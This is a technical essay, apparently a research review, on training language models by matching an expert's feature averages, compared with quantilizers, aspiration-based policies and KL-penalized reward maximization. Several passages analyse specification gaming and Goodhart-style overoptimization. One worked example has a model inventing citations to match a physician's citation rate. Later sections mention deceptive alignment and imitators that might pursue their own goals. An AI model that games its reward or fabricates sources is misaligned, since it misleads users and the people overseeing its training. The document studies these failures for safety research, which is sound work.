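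A model can match the expert's feature averages with very little variety in its responses. Abbeel and Ng use Carathéodory's theorem to show that a mixture of at most k + 1 policies can match k features. Applied to responses (a derivation, not a published result), the theorem implies that a model could match 3,000 averages exactly with only 3,001 different responses to a prompt, if it gave each one with the right probability.

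A kernel with an infinite feature list avoids this limit in principle, but not every kernel has one. *Feature Selection for Discovering Distributional Treatment Effect Modifiers* (2022) gives the example of the kernel (1 + xx′)², whose features are 1, √2x and x². Matching their averages fixes only the mean of x and the mean of its square, so a measurement that is −1 or 1 equally often matches one that is 0 three-quarters of the time and otherwise −2 or 2 equally often. *Kernel Mean Embedding of Distributions* explains that a kernel can tell all distributions apart only if its class of functions is rich enough to represent all the higher moments.

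The count is too pessimistic in one respect, because a language model with 1.5 billion parameters can produce only a tiny fraction of the possible distributions over 10⁴¹ strings. EBFT also matches its features separately for every prompt. By a rough count, a million prompts with 3,000 features each give 3 billion equations, more than the number of parameters. If the model can produce the expert's distribution, the equations might single it out.

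Research on the structure of language models makes this more plausible. In *Sequences of Logits Reveal the Low Rank Structure of Language Models* (2025), Golowich, Liu and Shetty arranged models' logits in matrices indexed by prompts and responses. In a wide range of modern models, these matrices had low approximate rank, meaning a few patterns account for most of their content. They could even generate a response to one prompt by combining a model's outputs on unrelated or nonsensical prompts. *Provably Learning from Modern Language Models via Low Logit Rank* (2025) describes a model of exactly low rank as essentially equivalent to a simple latent-variable model.

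However, the low rank of a model's logits doesn't imply that a frozen network's average activations determine which model in the family generated the text. A human expert may also fall outside the family.

### Dimension alone doesn't make averages hard to estimate

If every feature lies between 0 and 1, the number of demonstrations needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of features. With 10,000 demonstrations, there is a 95 percent probability that the largest error among the feature averages is at most 0.023 for a thousand features and 0.030 for a million.

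If the whole feature vector has length at most B, the number of features doesn't matter at all. For an average μ̂ of m independent demonstrations,

E‖μ̂ − μ_E‖² = (E‖φ‖² − ‖μ_E‖²) / m ≤ B² / m

EBFT rescales the activations of three layers to length 1 and joins them, so B² is 3. For a single prompt, 300 demonstrations would therefore bring the typical error down to 0.1, regardless of how many units the layers have. This figure covers all rewards w · φ with weights of length at most 1.

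Whitening removes this bound. If the trainer knows the exact matrix Σ = E[φφᵀ] and multiplies the features by its inverse square root, the average squared length of the whitened features is the trace of Σ⁻¹Σ, which equals the number of features d. If the model is already close to the expert, the typical error with m demonstrations is about √(d/m), so 3,000 features require about 300,000 demonstrations for an error of 0.1. Whitening scales up the directions in which the features are usually tiny until they count as much as the others, which also amplifies any noise in those directions.

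In return, a small whitened distance would give a stronger guarantee, which by a short derivation covers every reward w · φ whose mean square under the model is at most 1. Some of these rewards are close to zero for almost every response and very large for a few, so they take a lot of data to estimate.

EBFT doesn't get this stronger guarantee, because it estimates Σ from only four rollouts. Whitening then makes four different rollouts perpendicular and equally long, whatever their content, so the rewards depend only on how the demonstration relates to them. Let x₁ to x₄ be the coefficients of the combination of rollouts that best approximates the demonstration's features. The closeness term for rollout j is

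2xⱼ / √(x₁² + x₂² + x₃² + x₄²)

In a constructed example with coefficients of 0.4, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.2, the four rollouts earn rewards of about 1.51, 0.76, 0.76 and 0.76. They would earn the same rewards if every coefficient were ten times smaller. A demonstration that hardly resembles any of the rollouts therefore produces rewards as large as one that the rollouts reproduce almost perfectly. Whitening clearly helped in the experiments, but the bounds above don't explain why.

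### One demonstration is a noisy target

EBFT usually has one demonstration per prompt instead of 300. If an expert is brief in 60 percent of replies, a single demonstration gives a target of either 0 or 1 instead of 0.6, with a standard deviation of 0.49. These errors average out over prompts if the model responds similarly to similar prompts. Over 100 similar prompts, the typical error in the average falls to 0.05.

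But one demonstration per prompt can't show whether the expert's responses to the same prompt vary. One expert might be brief 60 percent of the time on every prompt, while another is always brief on a random 60 percent of prompts and never on the rest. If each prompt occurs once, their demonstrations look the same. A flexible enough model would get the lowest training loss by behaving like the second expert, because it could then match the features of every demonstration exactly.

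The noise also makes it hard to judge the result of training. Because the matching loss includes the expert's own variance, EBFT's loss of 0.258 on the coding questions is consistent with any squared gap from 0 to 0.258.

A second demonstration would solve this measurement problem. If y and y′ are independent expert responses to the same prompt, then

E[(μ_π − φ(y)) · (μ_π − φ(y′))] = ‖μ_π − μ_E‖²

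with no variance term. (This is a derivation and doesn't come from the paper.) A trainer would need pairs for only a few thousand held-out prompts, and could collect them easily when the expert is another language model.

### Equal averages can hide different dangers

Suppose an expert makes a dosing error in 1 percent of replies, regardless of the question. A model makes dosing errors only on questions about overdoses, which are 1 percent of the total, but it gets every one of them wrong. Both have an average error rate of 1 percent, so the model matches the expert exactly on that feature.

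Now suppose an error costs 1 point on an ordinary question and 100 on a question about an overdose. The expert's average cost is

0.01 × (0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × 100) = 0.0199

while the model's is 0.01 × 100 = 1, about 50 times as much. The reward depends on which question the error answers, so this is another case of a missing feature. A feature that records errors on overdose questions would reveal the difference, since its average is 0.0001 for the expert and 0.01 for the model. The designer has to think of overdoses in advance, though.

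EBFT's loss compares averages prompt by prompt, so it would detect the problem without a special feature. The average squared gap is

0.99 × 0.01² + 0.01 × 0.99² = 0.0099

A model that is brief 70 percent of the time instead of 60 has a squared gap of 0.01, so the loss gives this harmless change slightly more weight than wrong advice on every overdose question. Matching separately for each prompt reveals a concentrated failure but doesn't ensure that training prioritizes fixing it.

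### Discriminators of limited size

A discriminator doesn't depend on a designer's list of features, but its size limits what it can detect. Arora, Ge and colleagues (2017), in *Generalization and Equilibrium in Generative Adversarial Nets (GANs)*, studied a generator that simply stores m samples of real data and repeats them at random. They proved that no discriminator with p parameters can detect a difference larger than ε if m is at least on the order of

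p log(p/ε) / ε²

The proof works because a small change in a discriminator's parameters barely changes its output. Only a limited number of discriminators are therefore meaningfully different, and a large enough sample has almost the right average for all of them at once. Under other measures, the stored sample can be as far from the real distribution as possible. For example, if the data come from a continuous bell curve, the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the two is log 2, its maximum. Giving the discriminator more real examples doesn't help, because the limit comes from its number of parameters.

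Early image generators showed limited variety. In *Do GANs actually learn the distribution?* (2017), batches of 400 faces from one generator had at least a 50% chance of containing near-duplicates. By the birthday paradox, this suggests the generator could produce at most about 115,000 distinct faces, if all were equally likely. In a crude test with several discriminators, variety grew almost in proportion to discriminator size before leveling off.

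For text, this limit matters most when the discriminator is small. Ignoring constants and logarithms, a discriminator with a million parameters and ε = 0.1 could fail to distinguish the expert from a fixed set of 100 million responses. A user who asks one question would never notice that the set is limited. For a discriminator with 45 parameters, about the number in a logistic regression on 44 terms, a few thousand responses would be enough.

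Limited computation is a problem as well as size. *Minimax Optimality (Probably) Doesn't Imply Distribution Learning for GANs* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2022) uses pseudorandom generators, which turn a short random string into a longer one that no efficient program can tell from true randomness. A generator that expands 100 random bits into 200 can produce at most 2¹⁰⁰ of the 2²⁰⁰ possible strings, a tiny fraction. A discriminator could tell its output from true randomness with a list of those strings, but the list would be far too long for any practical discriminator.

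Chen and colleagues assume that a simple kind of pseudorandom generator exists, as cryptographers widely believe. They then prove that small neural networks can produce data that stay a fixed Wasserstein distance from the target, even though no discriminator network of polynomial size and smoothness can detect the difference. This holds with unlimited data and perfect training, and even when another network could represent the target exactly. In an experiment, standard discriminators trained against one candidate generator couldn't distinguish its output from uniform randomness.

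Neither result contradicts the bound for reward matching. If the true reward belongs to the discriminator's class, the model can't fall far behind the expert, however different the two distributions are. Arora and colleagues similarly note that if human vision works like a neural network of moderate size, fooling such networks is enough to make images look realistic. The same is probably true of a reader judging the tone of one medical reply. But as *From Approximation to Emergence* notes, a small discriminator distance could mean either that the distributions are close or that the class is too weak to tell them apart. The positive result on next-token prediction has the same limitation, because it also covers only bounded distinguishers.

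### Knowledge that the model doesn't have

No discriminator can tell from a reply alone whether an unfamiliar source exists. Suppose a physician cites a source in 40 percent of answers, always one they have read, while a model can recall a suitable source for only 10 percent of questions. To match the physician's citation rate, the model has to invent the rest, so at least three-quarters of its citations are false.

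An accurate feature for real citations doesn't necessarily fix this. The table shows the policies that minimize the sum of squared gaps in this constructed example.

| Features matched | Answers with a real source | Answers with an invented source |
|---|---|---|
| Cites a source | At most 10% | At least 30% |
| Cites a source; cites a real source | 10% | 30% |
| Cites a source; cites an invented source | 10% | 15% |
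| Cites an invented source | At most 10% | 0% |

In the second row, the model can't reach the target of 40 percent for real sources, and inventing sources doesn't add to the loss because it closes the other gap. In the third row, minimizing the loss produces a compromise. Only the last choice of features yields an honest model, because the trainer no longer tries to match the citation rate. When the model can't match the expert's averages, the outcome depends on how the loss weights the remaining gaps.

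Exact imitation of the text wouldn't solve the problem either. A physician with access to a baby's records might mention the baby's weight, which the parent's question doesn't include. A model that perfectly matched the distribution of such replies would state a plausible weight without access to the records.

*Sequence Model Imitation Learning with Unobserved Contexts* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2022) studies what happens when an expert has information that the learner lacks. In its simplest example, one of five options is correct throughout an episode, and the expert usually picks it. The learner doesn't know which option is correct, but after each choice it gets feedback that is sometimes wrong.

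A learner trained only on demonstrations treats its own past choices as if the expert had made them. Its belief that option c is correct is proportional to

P(c) × Π π_E(aᵢ | c) × P(feedbackᵢ | aᵢ, c)

where the product runs over past choices aᵢ. The factor π_E is a mistake when the learner made the choices itself. A learner that accounts for its own rollouts drops that factor.

Suppose, in a made-up example, that the expert is right 95 percent of the time and the feedback is right 70 percent of the time. The learner picks an option at random and gets negative feedback. With the extra factor, it assigns an 89 percent probability to its choice being correct, compared with 10 percent without the factor. If it repeats the choice and gets negative feedback again, the extra factor makes it even more confident that the choice was correct.

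Swamy and colleagues call this *latching*. In one of their settings, the off-policy learner kept repeating its first choice for 2,000 steps and was right a fifth of the time, the same as random guessing. In other settings it matched the expert, but a small change in the error rates could make it fail. The on-policy learner matched the expert wherever the feedback contained any information.

The remedy is to match moments on the learner's own rollouts, using functions of the whole history instead of the hidden information. The history must eventually reveal enough to replace what the expert knew, and some available policy must match the expert from then on. Under these conditions, reducing the reward-matching error to ε keeps the long-run average gap between learner and expert to at most ε per step. For matching on-policy action values, the bound is Hε, where H is the recoverability constant.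 For methods trained only on demonstrations, the bound adds up all the errors since the start of the episode, and in some problems the actual gap is about that large.

In another experiment, simulated robots had to run at a speed only the expert could see. Behavioral cloning performed worse when it was given a history of the last five steps. The on-policy method, DAgger, didn't show a similar decline, and with history it eventually predicted the expert's actions better. DAgger asks the expert for corrections, so this experiment doesn't test matching from demonstrations and rollouts alone.

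The remedy doesn't transfer to a single written reply. In text, the next state is always the old text plus the new token, whatever the hidden information is, so the model's own tokens are no evidence about that information. The corrected belief therefore doesn't change after the model reads the prompt. On-policy training could discourage a model from treating its own invented citation as evidence that the source exists, but it can't supply a real citation. That requires outside information in the history, such as search results or a follow-up message from the parent. The theorem also ignores mistakes the learner makes before it works out the hidden information, which matters because a parent may act on the first reply.

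### Missing what matters or copying the expert's faults

A larger class of features captures more of the reward, and with enough data it need not lead to memorizing the demonstrations. But more data won't correct the expert's own mistakes.

Suppose the physician gives a wrong dose in 1 percent of replies. If no feature tracks wrong doses, a model can match the physician's feature expectations with any rate of dosing errors. If a feature does track them, the model must also give a wrong dose in 1 percent of replies, and a model that never does so fails to match the physician.

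Syed and Schapire's method avoids this only if the designer knows whether more of each feature is good or bad. That is easy to judge for wrong doses but not for thousands of activations. An ordinary discriminator doesn't distinguish good features from bad ones, so it can reward outdated advice or a dismissive tone if these help it recognize the physician. A class that is too small can miss wrong doses, but one rich enough to detect them also trains the model to give them as often as the physician does.

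## Is matching an expert safer than maximizing a reward?

The safety argument for matching is that the expert reached the target averages through ordinary behavior, so a model can too, and once it has, stranger behavior can't improve its result. If the model instead maximizes a flawed score, the objective favors any reply that scores higher, however odd it is. A model that matches a physician may still give wrong doses exactly as often as the physician does, which is a serious fault but a familiar one.

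This argument has gaps. Many policies match the expert's feature averages, and some of them behave oddly. A model that lacks the expert's knowledge may be unable to match the averages by ordinary means, as with the physician's citations. Matching the averages also doesn't limit harm that the features don't measure. Two other designs also avoid maximization, and one of them limits such harm.

### Sampling from the top of a base distribution

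*New paper* (2015), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), summarizes a proposal by Jessica Taylor, then a researcher there, for a *quantilizer*. A quantilizer starts from a base distribution, such as the replies a physician might write, ranks the possible outputs by a score and picks one at random from the top fraction q. When q = 1, it imitates the base distribution, and as q shrinks, it comes closer to maximizing the score.

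Let D(y) be the base probability of reply y and Q(y) the quantilizer's. Replies in the top fraction have their probabilities divided by q, so that they add up to 1, and the rest get zero. (A reply on the boundary gets whatever is left over, which is at most D(y)/q.) So Q(y) ≤ D(y)/q for every reply. If c(y) is any harm that is never negative, then

E_Q[c] = Σ Q(y) c(y) ≤ Σ D(y) c(y) / q = E_D[c] / q

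The designer doesn't have to know what c measures. If the physician recommends a dangerous dose in 1 of 1,000 replies, a quantilizer with q = 0.1 does so in at most 1 of 100, even if every dangerous reply scores in the top tenth. Taylor also proved that no other strategy with the same limit guarantees better performance.

The bound assumes that hidden effects are never beneficial. Carey (2019) drops this assumption in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*. In a constructed example, nine out of ten expert replies do hidden good worth 1 point, and the tenth does hidden harm worth 9, so the average is zero. If the harmful replies also score highest, a quantilizer with q = 0.1 picks only those and averages −9. Carey proves that when hidden effects can be arbitrarily good or bad, only exact imitation of the expert's distribution has any guarantee. A policy that matches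 a list of averages usually doesn't imitate the expert exactly, so it has no guarantee.

For text, the limit also depends on what counts as one choice. (This is a derivation.) Picking a whole reply from the top half of replies at most doubles the expected harm. Picking each token from the top half of the token distribution could double it at every step, so after 100 tokens the limit is 2¹⁰⁰ times the base's expected harm, which is too large to be useful.

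Carey tested quantilizers on three simulated tasks with deliberately flawed scores. In one, a one-legged robot had to hop forward, but the score rewarded leaning forward. The quantilizers were policies trained by behavioral cloning on the best-scoring demonstrations. They beat reinforcement learning on the true objective in all three tasks. They clearly beat plain imitation only with the hopping robot, at q = 0.01, and did somewhat worse on the other two tasks. One of those, a pinball game, was the only task to which the guarantee applied. The results are therefore stronger evidence for staying near the demonstrations than for quantilizing.

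We can derive a similar limit for best-of-n sampling. A reply can win only if it is among the n drawn, so its probability is at most n times what it is under the base model. The expected harm is therefore also at most n times the base model's. This limit gives little protection when n is large and the base model is often wrong. In *From Curiosity to Caution*, Yu, Wu and Block (2026) used a reward model to pick among answers from a Llama model with 3 billion parameters. On grade-school math, accuracy peaked at 79.3 percent and fell to 71.5 percent at n = 512. On BIG-Bench Hard, a set of difficult reasoning tasks, it fell from 17.3 to 1.7 percent.

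Their remedy is to subtract a penalty for unusual answers from the reward model's score. A small network learns to predict the reward model's internal features on typical answers, and its error on a new answer measures how unusual that answer is. At n = 512, the penalty raised accuracy to 81.1 percent on the math problems and 11.0 percent on BIG-Bench Hard. Picking the most typical answer, without using the reward model's score, gave 22.1 percent on BIG-Bench Hard, so in this case typicality was a better guide than the score.

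*Quantilizers and Generative Models*, an online post, objects that quantilizing a language model gives little improvement for the compute it uses. Finding one answer in the top thousandth takes about 1,000 samples, and the post argues that training a bigger model for longer would probably be more competitive.

### Setting acceptable ranges

In *Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation*, Dima, Fischer and colleagues (2024) let the designer specify several measurements and a convex set of acceptable averages for them, called an *aspiration*, instead of a quantity to maximize. For example, a designer might ask that at least 90 percent of medical replies be helpful, that between 50 and 70 percent be brief, and that at most 0.1 percent contain a dosing error.

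The algorithm first finds a few reference policies whose averages surround a point in the acceptable set. It then passes the target forward one step at a time. At each step, the agent can choose one action freely, and it mixes in others that bring the expected total back toward the target. With a single measurement, for example, it might balance an action that makes the total too high with one that makes it too low. Dima and colleagues prove that the algorithm always meets a feasible aspiration in an environment that never returns to an earlier state.

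Text is such an environment, but the computation grows in proportion to the number of possible transitions, and text has an astronomical number of them. Dima and colleagues suggest approximating the reference policies with reinforcement learning and report encouraging preliminary results for a single measurement.

An agent can also meet a target for an average through extreme outcomes. If it has to buy ten apples on average, it could buy none half the time and twenty the other half. The proposal therefore uses further safety criteria to choose among the policies that meet the targets, such as low variance, staying close to a default policy, or avoiding states from which the agent could make the future very unpredictable. Dima and colleagues advise against maximizing these criteria, since that could bring back the original problem. The criteria are heuristics and don't bound unmeasured harm.

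### Which designs limit unmeasured harm?

Feature matching is an aspiration whose acceptable set is either the single point given by the expert's average feature values or a small region around that point. The demonstrations supply this target, so the designer doesn't have to choose it, but matching it still doesn't restrict harm that the features don't measure.

Matching can gain some of the quantilizer's protection by staying close to a trusted base model. The exponential tilt does this when the features are bounded, because it multiplies each probability by a limited factor. In the earlier example with three responses, the tilt that matched the expert's average of 1.0 multiplied the probability of the highest-scoring response by 3.1 and the others by less, so its expected harm is at most 3.1 times the base model's. A quantilizer with q = 0.5 gives the three responses probabilities of 0.2,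 0.6 and 0.2. It has the same average score but limits expected harm to twice the base model's, though its KL divergence is larger (0.33 compared with 0.24). The argument and numbers here are derivations, not published results.

| Design | Source of the target | Limit on unmeasured harm |
|---|---|---|
| Maximizing a score | None | None |
| Quantilizer | The top fraction q of a base distribution | 1/q times the base's harm |
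| Aspiration-based policy | Ranges chosen by the designer | None |
| Feature matching | Demonstrations | None |
| Feature matching by an exact tilt of a base model | Demonstrations | The largest probability ratio times the base's harm |

The limit in the last row could be enormous with thousands of features, and real training only approximates the tilt. The limit is also useless if the base model is dangerous.

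### When a KL penalty doesn't protect

RLHF's KL penalty also keeps a model near a base model. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) show that the penalty may not help if the reward has *heavy tails*, meaning that the probability of extreme scores shrinks more slowly than any exponential. The title refers to Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. They write the proxy reward as U = V + X, where V is true quality and X is error, and prove that with heavy tails a policy can reach any average proxy reward, however high, with a KL divergence from the base model as close to zero as desired.

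The method is to produce replies with extreme scores slightly more often. Suppose the base model's score exceeds t with probability 1/t³. A model that scores above 1,000 on 1 percent of replies, and otherwise behaves like the base model, raises its average score by about 15 points with a KL divergence of 0.15. Scoring above 100,000 on one reply in 10,000 raises the average by the same amount, but the divergence falls to 0.0024. If the extreme scores come from error, true quality hardly changes. "Catastrophic" therefore means that optimization achieves nothing, though the rare replies could also be harmful.

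With light tails, this trick requires a large divergence. If scores exceed t with probability e⁻ᵗ, either change raises the average by 10 points and produces a divergence of about 10. Kwa and colleagues prove that true quality grows without bound as the KL penalty weakens, provided that the error is light-tailed and independent of quality, and that quality has no upper limit.

Fixing the average proxy reward at the expert's level would limit the average, but not how the model reaches it. If the expert averages 15 points more than the base model, both policies in the example match the expert. Choosing the matching policy closest to the base model makes the problem worse, because the divergence approaches zero as the high scores become rarer and more extreme. (This is a derivation.) For objectives in which the benefit of a high average levels off, Kwa and colleagues similarly conclude that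 the near-optimal policies are all about as good as the base model.

Matching more than the mean does help. The objective of Rita and colleagues squares the difference between each reply's score and its demonstration's score, so a reply that scores 1,000 points above its demonstration has a loss of 1,000,000. If 1 percent of replies do this, they add 10,000 to the average loss, while falling 15 points short on every reply adds only 225. The variance penalty that made this objective a poor way to imitate varied behavior helps here by discouraging these extreme scores. Bounded features, such as whether a reply is brief, avoid the problem because they have no extreme values.

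Heavy tails may not be the main danger in practice. Kwa and colleagues found that scores from two open reward models looked light-tailed on text written by a language model. They also searched for token sequences with very high scores. Using the highest-scoring one in 1 percent of replies would raise the average score by only about 0.02 points, at a KL divergence of 13. They suspect that the overoptimization measured by Gao and colleagues comes from errors that depend on quality. Such errors can ruin the result even when the tails are light.

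Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, replace KL with the *Rényi divergence*, which puts more weight on large probability ratios. At order 2, it is the logarithm of the model's average ratio π/π₀, where π₀ is the base model, while KL averages the logarithms. In the constructed example, the first policy's divergence rises from 0.15 to 11.5 and the second's from 0.0024 to 16.1, so the more extreme policy is now the more expensive one. With a limit on the order-α divergence, the best policy normally has the form

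π(y) ∝ π₀(y) × max(r(y) − t, 0)^(1/(α − 1))

where r is the reward and t is a threshold. As α grows, the exponent approaches zero and every reply above the threshold gets the same boost, which is a quantilizer. (This last step is a derivation.)

Zhang and colleagues prove that the limit keeps the gain in proxy reward finite for a broad family of heavy tails. They also trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on rewards transformed to have heavier tails. Higher orders kept the proxy in closer agreement with a stronger reward model than KL did. Because they created the heavy tails themselves, the experiment doesn't show how often ordinary reward models need this protection.

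### The expert's level and the expert's faults

Matching keeps the model at the expert's level, although Syed and Schapire's method can do better if the designer knows which features are good. A quantilizer can also do better by choosing the best of what the expert would write, if the score is informative.

Another reply is to improve the expert. In Arbital's *Against mimicry*, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano suggests that a person could use one AI system to help produce demonstrations for training the next. The demonstrations would be better, but it would be harder to claim that they represent ordinary human behavior. *Quantilizers and Generative Models* raises a related concern that when very capable agents are used as a base, their actions are riskier as a class, and some may come from misaligned or deceptive agents.

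A designer can correct the expert's known faults. If physicians give wrong doses in 1 percent of replies, the designer can set that target to zero and match the rest, as in an aspiration. The expert's behavior then no longer shows that all the targets can be met together, so the designer has to check that the model can meet the new one without, for example, refusing to discuss doses. Unnoticed faults will remain, and a quantilizer can make them up to 1/q times as frequent.

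### When the model can't do what the expert does

The case for mimicry is that a model that copies its user never does anything the user wouldn't do. Christiano considers this a real advantage but argues that it disappears when the model can't copy the user exactly. In his example, a person stacks blocks in about 3 seconds 95 percent of the time and otherwise knocks them over. A robot needs 10 seconds to stack them, but it can knock them over just as the person does. Because the person never stacks slowly, the robot's behavior overlaps most with the person's if it fails every time. Always failing also minimizes the KL divergence from the robot's behavior to the person's and makes the two hardest to tell apart.

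Feature matching can avoid this failure, but only with suitable features. (The calculations that follow are not Christiano's.) If the only feature is whether the blocks end up stacked, the robot matches the person by succeeding slowly 95 percent of the time. Now add the time taken, and suppose that failures also take 3 seconds. If the robot succeeds with probability p, its average time is 3 + 7p seconds, and with time measured in seconds the loss is

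(p − 0.95)² + (7p)²

The minimum is at p = 0.019, so the robot fails 98 percent of the time. Changing only the unit of time, to minutes, divides the second term by 3,600, and the best policy then succeeds 94 percent of the time. The more capable the expert is compared with the model, the more often the model will be unable to match the expert's averages.

Christiano thinks the sensible fallback is to maximize a score, such as a learned reward for outcomes or a rater's score for how well an action reproduces the intended behavior. Either could rank slow success above failure for the robot, but maximizing it would bring back the risks of relying on an imperfect score.

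A model that imitates people well may also be dangerous. *Imitation learning considered unsafe?* argues that human decisions come from planning, so a competent imitator would probably learn a planning process too, one that might pursue its own goals. Cohen and Hutter (2025), in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, reject six arguments that an advanced system trained to imitate humans could cause human extinction, including one based on deceptive alignment. Their conclusion concerns supervised imitation of humans and doesn't necessarily extend to a model trained by reinforcement learning to match selected features, which has more freedom to depart from human behavior.

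### The best demonstration may not be expert behavior

All these methods treat demonstrations as samples of how the expert normally behaves. In *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) question whether an expert who wants to be understood should behave normally. They model a person and a robot as partners in a game where both receive the person's reward, but only the person knows what it is. The robot learns by watching and then acts alone.

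In one example, a person can make two items, each a paperclip or a staple. A robot can then make 90 paperclips, 90 staples, or 50 of each. Suppose, for illustration, that each paperclip is worth 0.52 points and each staple 0.48. An expert acting as if alone would make two paperclips, worth 1.04 points. The robot would infer only that paperclips are preferable and make 90 of them, worth 46.8. If the person instead makes one of each, they lose 0.04 points, but the robot infers that the two are about equally valuable and makes 50 of each, worth 50.

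Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that acting as an expert is in general not the best way to teach a robot, even when the robot expects expert behavior. In a navigation task, the robot learned little from an expert's route except where the highest reward was. It estimated rewards across the whole map better after seeing a route that passed several high-reward areas. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues, 2018) solved larger versions of the game with a faster algorithm. In those solutions, the person also acted to teach the robot, and the robot earned more reward by interpreting the person's behavior as teaching.

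This result is about learners that infer a reward, but demonstrations meant to teach can mislead a learner that matches feature averages. For example, a physician might write unusually long replies to unusual questions to show when a warning matters more than brevity. A learner that infers the reward could use these replies to work out the trade-off, but one that matches averages would copy the extra length. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expect people to depart from expert behavior in this way when they know they are teaching. A trainer who plans to match averages would therefore do better to collect replies that physicians wrote for patients, not to instruct a model.
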